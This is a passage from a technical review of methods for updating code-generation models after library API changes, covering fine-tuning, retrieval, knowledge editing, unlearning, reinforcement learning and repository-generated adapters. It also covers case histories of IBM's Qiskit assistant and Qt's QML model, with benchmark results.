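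On numba-cuda, training on the library itself raised the perfect-signature score by 13 points. PriCoder's examples show how the library's functions are used together, which a list of signatures does not. The trained models also called more of the functions a task required. On ndonnx, the three small models called an average of 47 per cent of these functions with documentation and 62 per cent after training. Documentation was better at preventing invented functions, which made up 1.6 per cent of library calls with documentation and 4.3 per cent after training.

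How well training could replace documentation depended heavily on the training set. With two training examples per function and no documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder reached less than a third of its score with documentation. Training on PriCoder's thousands of examples produced 84 per cent of the gain from documentation on ndonnx and more than twice the gain from documentation on numba-cuda. But the documentation in those comparisons consisted of signatures and descriptions, and fuller documentation would have been harder to match.

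The three search methods that Zhang and colleagues tested found only 19 to 23 per cent of the necessary ndonnx functions and 4 to 10 per cent of the necessary numba-cuda functions. Adding the search results to the trained models' prompts lowered pass@1 in 13 of 18 cases. The largest fall was for Llama on ndonnx, from 32.31 to 22.78 per cent.

One reason may be that PriCoder trains without documentation in the prompt, so the model gets no practice ignoring irrelevant pages. RAFT provides that practice, but such training may store little in the weights, as the experiment by Zan and colleagues suggested. A team that expects to supply documentation would therefore want different training examples from a team that doesn't.

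Irrelevant documentation can also harm ordinary programming. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 85.4 per cent of a standard set of Python problems that need no special library. When every prompt included numba-cuda pages found by a simple search, it solved 59.0 per cent, sometimes failing because it tried to use the graphics processor for a trivial task. After training on numba-cuda, it solved 84.0 per cent. This is evidence against retrieving documentation for every prompt. A tool that searches only when a program uses the library would avoid most of the problem.

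### Documentation that contradicts old habits

Documentation for a changed library may contradict thousands of examples of the old usage that the model has seen, a conflict that is small when the library is new to the model. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 270 changes to popular Python libraries in releases after December 2023: 45 deprecated or removed functions with a recommended replacement, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. The 11 models, which included CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o mini, had training cutoffs before that date and are far behind current models.

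Each prompt described the change and told the model to write a short program demonstrating the updated function. Another model judged whether the program showed any attempt to follow the update. If it did, the researchers ran it in the new version of the library and counted it as executable unless it crashed.

On average, models given only the description of the change tried to follow the update in 74.6 per cent of programs, and 42.6 per cent of those programs ran. Adding the function's documentation raised these figures to 92.9 and 66.4 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives a rough overall success rate of 32 per cent without the documentation and 62 per cent with it. When the models also reasoned in writing and checked their own code, the share of attempts that ran rose to about 74 per cent.

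In one failure, the prompt documented `numpy.unique_values`, a function added in NumPy 2.0, but GPT-4o mini used the older `numpy.unique` and named the result `unique_values`. Ashik and colleagues present such cases as a conflict between the prompt and what the model learned in training, and conclude that outdated patterns persist even when the prompt includes the update.

The detailed results support a weaker conclusion. With the documentation, models followed 87 per cent of modifications but about 97 per cent of additions, as expected if old usage interfered. Among the programs that followed the change, 58 per cent of those using modified functions ran, compared with 64 per cent of those using new ones. But almost all of that difference comes from one model, CodeLlama 13B, which scored only 14 per cent on modified functions. Without it, the averages are 62.6 and 62.9 per cent.

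Clear reversion to old functions was also rare. When the models had the documentation, reasoned in writing and checked their own work, they made no attempt to follow the update in 195 of about 2,970 programs. Of these 195, 16.4 per cent used only the old function and 12.3 per cent mixed old and new, together about 2 per cent of all programs. Another 42.1 per cent left the change out, and some of these may also reflect the models' earlier training. Wrong parameters were more common, causing 26.6 per cent of the 781 crashes, though the study does not separate outdated parameters from invented ones. Reversion may be more frequent in ordinary use, because the models were told to look for the deprecated function when checking their work.

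The documentation therefore overrode most of these models' previously learned usage when the prompt named the change and asked for it. The study did not test whether the models can find the change in the documentation on their own, as they would have to if a programmer asked them to load a semicolon-separated file without mentioning that `sep` has become `delimiter`.

### Whole frameworks and coding agents

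The documentation for a few functions fits in a prompt, but a programmer new to a large framework does not know which functions to look up. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training with retrieval for large frameworks. The researchers collected the documentation, source code and examples of 11 recent frameworks, which average 77,000 lines of code. Models had to write 131 central functions from 25 real projects built with some of these frameworks. For the frameworks without suitable projects, the researchers wrote 107 multiple-choice questions.

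The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B in per cent, averaged over the fields that the frameworks belong to.

| Method | Programs that passed | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.5 | 29.7 |
| LoRA adapter | 6.5 | 26.7 |
| Retrieval | 7.4 | 30.3 |

Training and retrieval both helped the model answer questions, but neither helped it write working programs. Models trained on signatures and source code showed the same gap between recall and use. The differences between the programming scores are too small to show which method is better. The trained models' averages are below the original's, but a fall from 22.2 to 16.7 per cent in a single field, tools for making models more efficient, is enough to explain this.

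Jiang and colleagues also report that training worked less well for larger frameworks, while framework size made no difference to retrieval. When they trained the model on one framework and then on another from a different field, its pass rate on the first fell from 7.1 to 3.6 per cent. They interpret this as forgetting, but the fall could be chance, since the rates match two and then one solved task out of 28.

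A coding agent did far better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6.1 per cent of the tasks when it wrote an answer directly, and 34.2 per cent when it worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which let it search the framework's files and the project, run its code and try again. On frameworks for building retrieval systems, the agent solved 62.5 per cent, while every model without such access scored zero. The agent processed about 620,000 tokens per task, compared with 1,760 when the model answered directly.

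That gain cannot all be due to the documentation, because the agent could also read the project's other code and correct its own mistakes. The model's ability mattered too. Two open-source agents using Qwen2.5-Coder 32B had the same access but solved only 4.5 and 3.6 per cent, less than the 5.2 per cent the model solved without an agent. Jiang and colleagues saw the agents lose track of the task and repeat searches.

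None of these studies tested a model that was trained on a library and could also look things up, run its code and revise it. PriCoder's advantage over documentation was measured on programs written in a single pass, where the model can't correct a wrong parameter name. An agent that runs `load_readings("june.csv", sep=";")` sees the TypeError and can open the manual, so training would help only if it saved time or prevented errors that don't cause a crash.

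## Experiments with smaller, targeted changes to the weights

Keeping a model up to date would take less compute if each release needed only a small correction to the weights, or if one round of training prepared the model for later releases. Such a method can replace a full training run only if, even after many updates, the model can use the new API in tasks it has not seen and keeps its other programming skills.

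### Editing a single association

Knowledge editing changes a few weights so that a model responds differently in one kind of context. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, compared ten such methods. One of them, ROME, treats a weight matrix $W$ in the middle of the model as a memory. A vector $k$ that represents the context goes in, and a vector $Wk$ that influences the next tokens comes out. For gauge, the context might be the code up to `load_readings("june.csv",`, with the vector $k^*$. ROME searches for an output $v^*$ that makes the model continue with `delimiter`, then changes the matrix so that $k^*$ produces it. In its simplest form, the new matrix is

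$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^*}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other context $k$, the output shifts by $v^* - Wk^*$ times the factor $k^{*\top}k / k^{*\top}k^*$, which is near 1 when the two vectors are alike and 0 when they are perpendicular. (ROME also adjusts the change to protect common contexts.) The edit therefore works on a new task only if the model represents that task's code much as it represented the original example, and it also changes the output for unrelated code whose vector overlaps with $k^*$. Facts about the world suit this method because they have a clear subject, such as a country's name. Many different pieces of code can lead up to the same function call, and Lin and colleagues suggest that this is why the method works poorly for APIs.

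*Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* tests seven editing methods on three open models with about 7 billion weights each. The researchers invented changes to 140 Python functions, such as a `max` that returns both a value and its position, and ran the models' programs with the changed functions. The table gives pass@5, averaged over the models. The unedited models score 1.00 on both sets of problems, presumably with the original functions.

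| Method | Changed functions, one edit | Changed functions, successive edits | Other functions, one edit | Other functions, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| FT-L | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| A-GRACE | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| MALMEN | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| PMET | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |

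ROME, MEMIT and PMET all locate particular weights and rewrite them. A single edit with any of these methods lowered the models' scores on problems unrelated to the change by 42 to 51 points. Successive edits reduced every score to zero, and after those with PMET, one model produced little except `defdefdef`.

GRACE was the most stable because it leaves the original weights unchanged. It keeps each correction in a separate table and substitutes it when the model's internal state is close to a stored one. This seldom happens in new code. When Lin and colleagues used GRACE to correct Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, the model wrote the new function for 97.8 per cent of the edited prompts but only 2.8 per cent of the time in different code, compared with 2.6 per cent before the edit. GRACE is therefore stable partly because its corrections rarely take effect.

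Programs can also pass without using the changed function. On problems where the unedited CodeLlama had used the function, the model edited with GRACE solved 41 per cent, but only 13 per cent by using the changed function. The researchers wrote another set of problems that a program could solve only by using the changed function. The unedited models solved 40 to 80 per cent of these, and no edited model solved more than 20 per cent. Every score on this set is a multiple of 10 per cent, so it probably contains only about ten problems. The changes were unusually hard to learn, because the models had seen functions like `max` far more often than anything in a new library.

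### Correcting real deprecated functions

Lin and colleagues used real replacements, such as `torch.linalg.svd` for PyTorch's older `torch.svd`. They took public code that calls the newer function, cut it off just before the call and kept the cases in which the model continued with the deprecated one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the edited Qwen2.5-Coder 3B wrote the right function on the next line. For unrelated code, the right function is the one the model wrote before the edit.

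| Method | Edited prompt | Different code, same function | Unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 | 2.6 | 99.3 |
| ROME | 2.0 | 4.4 | 43.8 |
| GRACE | 97.8 | 2.8 | 99.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1 | 71.4 | 49.2 |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
| REPLACEAPI | 97.8 | 97.2 | 99.2 |

AdaLoRA is a form of LoRA that gives more trainable weights to the parts of the model that matter most for the task. It carried the correction into new code but changed the model's choice of function in half of the unrelated cases. AdaLoRA-L, which Lin and colleagues developed, limits the training to selected layers. For each function, it gives layer $i$ the score

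$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}}\right)^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ are the layer's $n$ trainable weights and $L$ is the loss on the new function's name. Layers that score highly for every function stay frozen, and the method trains those that score highly only for the function in question. A correction took about four seconds. On general Python problems, pass@1 slipped from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent, whereas AdaLoRA lowered it to 36.6.

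REPLACEAPI, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, changes no weights. It searches the finished output for deprecated names, replaces them using a list and has the model continue from there. Lin and colleagues argue that editing is better at getting the API call's arguments right, because on the prompts used for the edit, AdaLoRA-L reproduced the entire line in 63.9 per cent of cases and REPLACEAPI in 22.8. In different code the figures were 21.4 and 22.8 per cent, and REPLACEAPI also scored higher on the two other models in the study. The main drawback of REPLACEAPI is that each completion took about twice as long.

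### Training against the old function

Lin and colleagues also summarise *CodeSync* (2025), a benchmark of real changes to function parameters. One task is to correct a call to `flask.json.load` that still passes the parameter `app`. *CodeSync* tests LoRA adapters trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning and by DPO, SimPO and ORPO, which learn from comparisons between better and worse answers. DPO did best, raising the CodeBLEU score from 32.68 to 44.95 out of 100. CodeBLEU measures how closely a program resembles a reference in text and structure, so it does not show how many of the corrected calls would run. DPO, SimPO and ORPO took two to three times as long as ordinary LoRA training.

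Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, combine such a comparison with machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain text. Unlearning alone may leave a model that avoids `sep` but doesn't know what to write instead. Their method, CURE, therefore adds a second term to the unlearning loss:

$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\log P(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log P(y^- \mid x)}{|y^-|}\right)$$

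Here $x$ is the code so far, $y^+$ is a continuation that uses the new function, $y^-$ is one that uses the deprecated function, and $|y|$ is a continuation's length in tokens. $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as $y^+$ becomes more probable per token relative to $y^-$.

The training data covered 145 replacements of deprecated functions in eight Python libraries. On the training examples, StarCoder2 3B originally wrote the deprecated function in 57.4 per cent of cases and its replacement in 7.2 per cent. An unlearning method called PROD changed these figures to 11.7 and 18.6 per cent, so the model usually wrote neither. After CURE with PROD, the model wrote the deprecated function in 4.2 per cent of cases and the replacement in 51.6 per cent.

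The benefit was smaller in new code, where the four models tested initially wrote deprecated functions in only 4.9 to 10.8 per cent of cases. All the methods reduced these rates. Tran and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general skill, but with this version of CURE, pass@1 on a standard set of Python problems fell by 1.4 to 2.8 points in all four models. For StarCoder2, it fell from 18.0 to 15.2 per cent.

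In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) question whether training should promote a single replacement for a deprecated function. When a model completed the same piece of code five times, one completion used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, and three used other plausible functions. The researchers compared eight unlearning methods on three models and found the best balance with Gradient Difference, which makes deprecated examples less likely while training on examples the model should retain.

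Functions deprecated after a model's cutoff were considerably harder to suppress than those deprecated before it. This seriously limits unlearning as a way to update a model, because a new release deprecates functions that the model has only seen as current. Unlearning is also a poor choice when some users still use gauge 1.0.

### Rewarding correct migration

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used it to train models to update code according to release notes. They collected about 2,000 examples based on real changes to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch. For each example, GPT-4 wrote an old and a new version of a short program, and experts checked them. During training, the model receives a description of the change and the old program, and must write the new one. For example, if a library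 renamed the argument `sep` to `delimiter`, the model would have to change a call that uses `sep` to use `delimiter`.

Each answer gains or loses a point for its format. The code itself earns

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if it is not valid Python} \\ 3.5\,s - 1.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is its similarity to the reference program, from 0 to 1. The training algorithm compares eight answers to the same task and favours the better ones. If the reward depended on an exact match, eight valid but imperfect answers would all score the same, and the model would learn nothing from them. In a test of the two rewards, exact matching raised pass@1 by 1.1 points and similarity raised it by 7.4.

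Wu and colleagues tested the models on CodeUpdateArena, the benchmark of invented API changes, with each change described in the prompt. The table gives pass@1 in per cent, with reinforcement-learning results taken from the better of two algorithms.

| Model and training | CodeUpdateArena | General Python problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, original | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 69.4 | 70.2 |
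| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, ReCode | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B, original | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 7B, ReCode | 63.6 | 68.9 |

The trained Qwen model also beat an untrained version with 32 billion weights, which scored 75.7 per cent. But the original DeepSeek model's score of 59.1 per cent is far above the 11.8 per cent that the benchmark's creators reported for DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 with the same kind of prompt. Wu and colleagues removed faulty tasks and appear to have counted every program that passed the tests, including those that would also pass with the old function. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from solving tasks without the new feature.

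ReCode keeps the description of the new API in the prompt when the model is used, rather than storing the API in the weights. A later release needs only a new description, so updates do not accumulate in the weights. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 questions that each involved changes to several functions. On these, ReCode raised Qwen's score from 7 correct answers (35 per cent) to 12 (60 per cent).

### Generating an adapter from a repository

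Another way to avoid training for each library is to train a second network, called a hypernetwork, that produces the adapter. Hotsko, Li and colleagues (2026) built one in *Code2LoRA* that takes a code repository as its input.

An existing embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its content, reads each file in pieces of up to 4,096 tokens. Averaging the results gives a vector $f_i$ of 1,024 numbers for file $i$. Code2LoRA then describes the whole repository by joining a weighted average of the file vectors to the largest value in each position:

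$$e = \left[\sum_i w_i f_i \,;\; \max_i f_i\right]$$

The weight $w_i$ depends on the file's size, its location and how distinctive its content is. The result always has 2,048 numbers, however large the repository.

The hypernetwork condenses $e$ into 512 numbers, $h$. From these it calculates the two thin matrices of a rank-16 adapter for each of seven kinds of weight matrix in the language model:

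$$A_m = \tanh(\text{Head}^A_m(h))\,e^{s^A_m}, \qquad B_m = \tanh(\text{Head}^B_m(h))\,e^{s^B_m}$$

Each "head" is a trained output layer, $\tanh$ keeps the entries between −1 and 1, and $s^A_m$ and $s^B_m$ are learned scales. The language model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, uses the same adapter matrices in all 28 layers, so an adapter has about 660,000 weights, compared with 340 million in the hypernetwork. During training, the language model attempts a task with the generated adapter attached, and the loss is used to update only the hypernetwork.

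The task was to fill in the expected value in a software test, such as the 30 in `assert len(readings) == 30`. The benchmark, RepoPeftBench, contains 604 Python repositories. The researchers trained on 409 of them and tested on held-out tasks from those repositories and tasks from 52 unseen repositories. They took some tasks from a single snapshot of each repository and others from its commit history (the recorded changes to its code). The commit-history evaluation omitted a few repositories with too little history. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

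| Method | Snapshot, unseen | Snapshot, known | Commits, unseen | Commits, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.7 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 29.3 |
| Retrieval | 47.6 | 48.0 | 36.8 | 37.4 |
| Definitions of imported functions in the prompt | 49.1 | 50.0 | 36.5 | 36.9 |
| Full training on all repositories | 51.4 | 55.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Full training plus retrieval | 54.1 | 56.8 | not reported | not reported |
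| One LoRA adapter for all repositories | 47.4 | 50.4 | 55.1 | 61.3 |
| One LoRA adapter per repository | not applicable | 64.0 | not applicable | 64.2 |
| Code2LoRA, from a snapshot | 63.8 | 66.2 | 55.7 | 60.6 |
| Code2LoRA, from commits | not applicable | not applicable | 60.3 | 64.5 |

On the snapshot tasks, Code2LoRA beat the best alternative for unseen repositories by 9.7 points. But the shared adapter was a weak baseline there, because it failed about a third of the tasks the original model could solve and usually kept writing after the end of the answer. The shared adapter did much better on the commit tasks, where an adapter generated from a snapshot scored 0.6 points higher than the shared one on unseen repositories and 0.7 points lower on known ones.

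The generated adapters show little sign of holding exact API details. When the missing value in an unseen repository was a function call, Code2LoRA scored 32.0 per cent and the shared adapter 31.8. The repository vector also limits how much detail can reach the adapter. At 32 bits per number, it contains 65,536 bits. Even with perfect encoding, that is enough for about 330 functions at the earlier estimate of 200 bits each.

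Hotsko and colleagues also measured how similar the adapters for different repositories were, after subtracting the average adapter. The similarities ranged from −1 to 1, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.94. They interpret this as diversity, but a standard deviation that large means most values were close to −1 or 1. The adapters therefore differed mainly along a single direction and could hold little information specific to each library.

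Larger hypernetworks may convey more information. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) tested hypernetworks with 167 million to 2.8 billion weights on facts from Wikidata, a public database. Performance improved predictably as the hypernetworks grew, but enlarging the language model that received the adapter helped substantially more. These hypernetworks took written facts as input, whereas a larger version of Code2LoRA would still depend on 2,048 numbers per repository.

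### Following a repository commit by commit

The second version, Code2LoRA-Evo, updates the adapter as the repository changes. It turns the code difference in each commit into a vector $e_t$ and combines that with a running summary $z$:

$$z_t = \text{GRU}(\text{LayerNorm}(\text{Linear}(e_t)),\, z_{t-1})$$

A GRU is a small network that learns how much of the old summary to keep and how much new information to add. The functions applied to $e_t$ adjust its size and scale. The first summary comes from the repository's initial code, and each later summary replaces $e$ when generating an adapter.

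On unseen repositories, this version beat the shared adapter by 5.2 points. Over about 130 commits per repository, the lead grew from about 3.5 points on early commits to about 6 on late ones. On 92 repositories created after 1 April 2025, the lead was only 1.8 points.

Training the hypernetwork took about 17 hours on one H100 graphics processor for the snapshot version and a further 24 hours for the commit version. Training a separate adapter for each of the 409 repositories took about 41 hours in total. Once the hypernetwork has the vector or summary for an additional repository, it can produce an adapter in under 10 milliseconds. Updating the summary took 21 to 247 seconds, mostly for fetching and parsing the code. Each summary takes up about 8 kilobytes, so a team could keep one for every release and still generate an adapter for gauge 1.0. Hotsko and colleagues did not test this use,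 or whether an attached adapter harms performance on unrelated programming tasks.

Code2LoRA-Evo is the only one of these methods tested on a long series of real changes. But those changes were commits to the project the model was working on, whereas a library user needs to follow releases of code written elsewhere. The tests also compared code as text without running it. The editing study did run programs after successive changes, but the changes were invented. The other results come from single corrections or from one round of training on many changes together, so they don't show whether a model could learn successive releases of a real library.

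## Two case histories, from IBM and Qt

IBM and the software company Qt each trained models on their own library, released them to users and published the scores. Both have since closed the product that offered the models. Their histories show what short experiments cannot, such as how long retraining took after a release and whether the company kept doing it. They are weaker evidence about causes, because the companies often changed the starting model, the training data and the library version together from one model to the next. Each company also reported its scores on a benchmark it had created.

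### IBM's first Qiskit model

IBM develops Qiskit, the quantum-computing library that Rasyidi and Faiz used for their drift matrix. In *Qiskit Code Assistant*, Dupuis, Buratti and colleagues (2024) further trained Granite 20B, an IBM code model with 20 billion weights. On 19 April 2024, they collected the public GitHub repositories that had "qiskit" in their name or description and a permissive licence. They removed duplicates, files not updated after 2022 and code that used deprecated features. This left 88 million tokens, 80 million of which were not in Granite's earlier training data.

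Code and tutorials from Qiskit's official repositories made up 12 per cent of this text. The researchers repeated the official material 10 to 11 times in each pass over the data, which raised its share to 59 per cent. They trained for about three passes, so each official file appeared more than 30 times. They had tried several mixtures and kept the one that scored best on their benchmark, which may have inflated the final score slightly.

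After the continued pretraining, IBM fine-tuned the model on general conversations and code changes. It added 2,700 questions and answers that another model had generated from Qiskit tutorials, and 1,000 generated tasks with solutions that had passed tests.

The benchmark, Qiskit HumanEval, had 101 tasks at the time. In each, the model completes a Python function from its name and description, and tests run the result in Qiskit 1.0.2, then the latest version. Granite's score rose from 20.79 to 46.53 per cent, or from 21 tasks to 47. The best of the other models tested, DeepSeek-Coder 33B, solved 39.6 per cent. On general Python problems, Granite's score fell from 38.41 to 36.58 per cent, a difference of three problems out of 164, which is too few to show that the model had forgotten anything.

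Dupuis and colleagues report scores only from before and after the whole process, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from continued pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. Their training text also contained much more than a library's own source code. Nearly nine-tenths of it came from unofficial repositories, presumably in large part programs that use Qiskit.

### A second round with a stronger starting model

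A year later, IBM repeated the work on Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. *Quantum Verifiable Rewards for Post-Training Qiskit Code Assistant* (Dupuis, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) reports training on 82 million tokens, or about 70 million without repeats. Most of the text was again public code, but about 3 per cent consisted of generated tasks with solutions that had passed tests.

This time they trained a LoRA adapter, on the version of Qwen that only continues text. They then merged the result with Qwen's instruction-following version, using spherical interpolation. For corresponding weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ from the two models, treated as vectors with an angle $\Omega$ between them, the merged weights are

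$$W = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,W_1 + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin \Omega}\,W_2$$

where $t$ runs from 0 (only the first model) to 1 (only the second). When the angle is small, this is almost an ordinary weighted average. Merging lets a developer combine new knowledge of a library with the ability to follow instructions, without repeating the instruction training.

The researchers then trained the merged model on the results of running code. For DPO, they generated 16 programs for each task, ran them, and paired a program that passed with the most similar one that failed, so that the model would learn the small differences that make code fail. This produced about 4,900 pairs. They also used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote 32 programs for each task and was rewarded mainly for the share of tests each one passed. About a tenth of the generated problems required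 access to IBM's quantum computing service.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt. The harder test uses the same Qiskit tasks but leaves out the import lines, so the model has to import the right modules itself.

| Model | Qiskit tasks | Harder Qiskit test | General Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B Instruct | 39.73 | 18.54 | 81.70 |
| After continued pretraining and merging | 45.03 | 22.51 | 89.02 |
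| After DPO as well | 50.33 | 26.49 | 89.02 |
| After DPO and GRPO | 45.69 | 28.48 | 88.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, no Qiskit training | 51.65 | 25.82 | 92.68 |

Continued pretraining and merging added 5.3 percentage points, and DPO added another 5.3. The best trained model solved 76 of the 151 tasks, two fewer than a general model with more than 30 times as many weights. GRPO helped only on the harder test. Fine-tuning on 10,076 examples that explained the physics behind each task left the Qiskit score at about 44 per cent, and the resulting models tended to make more coding errors.

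With 64 attempts per task, the original Qwen model and most of the trained ones solved about 73 per cent of the Qiskit tasks. On this test, training mainly made a correct first attempt more likely, much as CERT did for pandas. On the harder test, the trained models stayed ahead of the original however many attempts they had, and the best one led by 12 to 16 points. Training therefore seems to have taught the model something about Qiskit's modules that the original could not make up for with extra attempts.

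### Why the gain shrank

The whole process added 25.7 points to Granite's score in 2024, but only 10.6 points to Qwen's in 2025. The two gains are not strictly comparable, because the benchmark had grown from 101 to 151 tasks and Qiskit had changed. Qwen's starting model had also already received instruction training, unlike Granite's.

Qwen most likely gained less because it was already better at Qiskit. Before IBM trained it on Qiskit, it scored nearly twice as high as Granite had, despite having fewer weights. Its developers had presumably trained it on a good deal of public Qiskit code, so some of IBM's text would have repeated that material.

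IBM's next model fits this explanation. Mistral Small 3.2, a general model with 24 billion weights, scored 32.45 per cent in the tests by Dupuis and colleagues. IBM's documentation page *Qiskit Code Assistant* reports 47.02 per cent for the version trained on Qiskit, a gain of 14.6 points. The three starting models scored between 21 and 40 per cent before training and between 46 and 51 afterwards, with the weaker models gaining more. Three models are not enough to establish a rule, though, and some of IBM's smaller models ended up far lower.

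### Keeping up with Qiskit's releases

IBM lists six released models, with the newest version of Qiskit covered by their training data. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Released | Qiskit version | Qiskit tasks | Harder Qiskit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | November 2024 | 1.2 | 44.37 | 17.88 |
| Granite 8B, second version | February 2025 | 1.3 | 38.41 | 15.89 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | June 2025 | 2.0 | 24.50 | 9.93 |
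| Granite 3.3 8B | June 2025 | 2.0 | 27.15 | 14.57 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | June 2025 | 2.0 | 49.01 | 25.17 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | January 2026 | 2.2 | 47.02 | 32.45 |

Qiskit 1.3 came out in November 2024, and IBM released a model trained on it three months later. Qiskit 2.0 followed in March 2025, so that model covered the latest major version for only about a month. IBM released models trained on 2.0 about three months after that version came out. IBM controls both the library and the training, so it can presumably work faster than an outsider, but even its models were out of date for much of the time.

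Retraining also didn't keep the scores steady. Scores for the Granite models with 8 billion weights fell from 44.37 to 38.41 per cent, and their successors scored below 30. IBM gives no reason. The later models had different starting points, and the test may have become harder if IBM ran it with the newest Qiskit each time. A single training run can also make a large difference. IBM's *mistral-small-3.2-24b-qiskit*, the model card for an earlier version of the Mistral model, reports 40.39 per cent on the Qiskit tasks and 20.53 on the harder test, well below the scores of the later version built on the same starting model.

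These figures don't show whether the models could still write code for older versions of Qiskit. IBM filtered deprecated code out of the training data, and it reports only one score per model on each test.

### General models with retrieval and repair

In March 2026, Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues at the quantum software company QCentroid asked whether specialised training was still worthwhile. *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation* reports their tests of 15 general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the 151 tasks. Each model first worked from the task alone. In the second condition, the researchers searched Qiskit's documentation and source code and added the four best passages to the prompt. In the third, they also ran the model's program and returned any error message, allowing up to five repairs. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of the models solved.

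| Model | Task only | With retrieval | With up to five repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Granite 20B from 2024 | 46.5 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 46.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6 | 60.3 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9 | 64.2 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.5 | 64.9 | 81.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 85.4 |

Retrieval made little difference overall. It raised the scores of eight models, lowered those of five and left two unchanged, for an average gain of 0.7 points. Most of the models that gained were OpenAI's, possibly because the researchers had used only OpenAI models to choose their search method. Documentation gave no consistent benefit until the researchers added source code, and supplying ten or more passages instead of four made the results worse.

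The repair loop helped every model, and nine of the 15 scored above 75 per cent with it. But the error messages came from the same tests that graded the programs. A failed check can reveal part of the expected answer, such as the number of quantum bits a circuit should have. Programmers who ask for new code seldom have such tests. Errors such as a missing module would appear whenever someone ran the program, so part of the gain would carry over to ordinary use. Extra attempts also help without feedback, as the scores of IBM's Qwen models with 64 attempts show.

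The comparison with specialised training is much less informative. Novo and colleagues copied the score for IBM's model from the 2024 paper, which used 101 tasks and an older version of Qiskit, rather than running the model themselves. They describe it as the only publicly reported model of its kind with comparable results, although IBM had published the 50.33 per cent score on 151 tasks in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any help would still beat that score by 19 points. However, the benchmark has been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its tasks, as the researchers acknowledge.

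The results show that someone who wanted working Qiskit code in early 2026 would have done better with a leading general model than with IBM's specialised ones. But the general models were newer and probably far larger, so the results don't establish that retrieval or repair works better than training. Given only the task, GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored slightly below the trained Granite model. A fair test of the methods would compare one model with and without Qiskit training, giving both versions the same documentation and the same chances to repair their code.

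### The end of IBM's hosted service

IBM opened a preview of its Qiskit assistant to premium customers on 16 September 2024. According to IBM's changelog for the product, *Qiskit Code Assistant* (2026), the company moved the service to the Mistral model on 28 October 2025 and closed it on 29 May 2026. It also archived the extensions that connected the assistant to two popular code editors.

IBM attributes the closure to feedback and usage patterns in *Upcoming discontinuation of Qiskit Code Assistant service*. It says more users were running the models on their own computers, in editors they already used. The models remain available for that purpose. IBM published no usage figures, and it did not say that the models had become uncompetitive or too expensive to retrain. The closure is therefore evidence about how people wanted to run the assistant, but hardly any evidence about whether training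 on Qiskit had worked. The newest model IBM lists is still the one from January 2026, trained on Qiskit 2.2.

### What Qt trained for QML

Qt is a framework for building graphical interfaces, and QML is its language for describing what appears on the screen, such as buttons, sliders and dialogs. *CodeLlama-13B-QML Released on Hugging Face* (Schneider, 2025) describes how the company that makes Qt adapted CodeLlama 13B to complete QML code. The company had its own developers write examples instead of collecting public code. They began by November 2023, and at one point three experienced QML developers worked on this full time. By January 2025, they had written more than 4,000 snippets and checked them all by hand against Qt 6.8. The company used these snippets to train a LoRA adapter.

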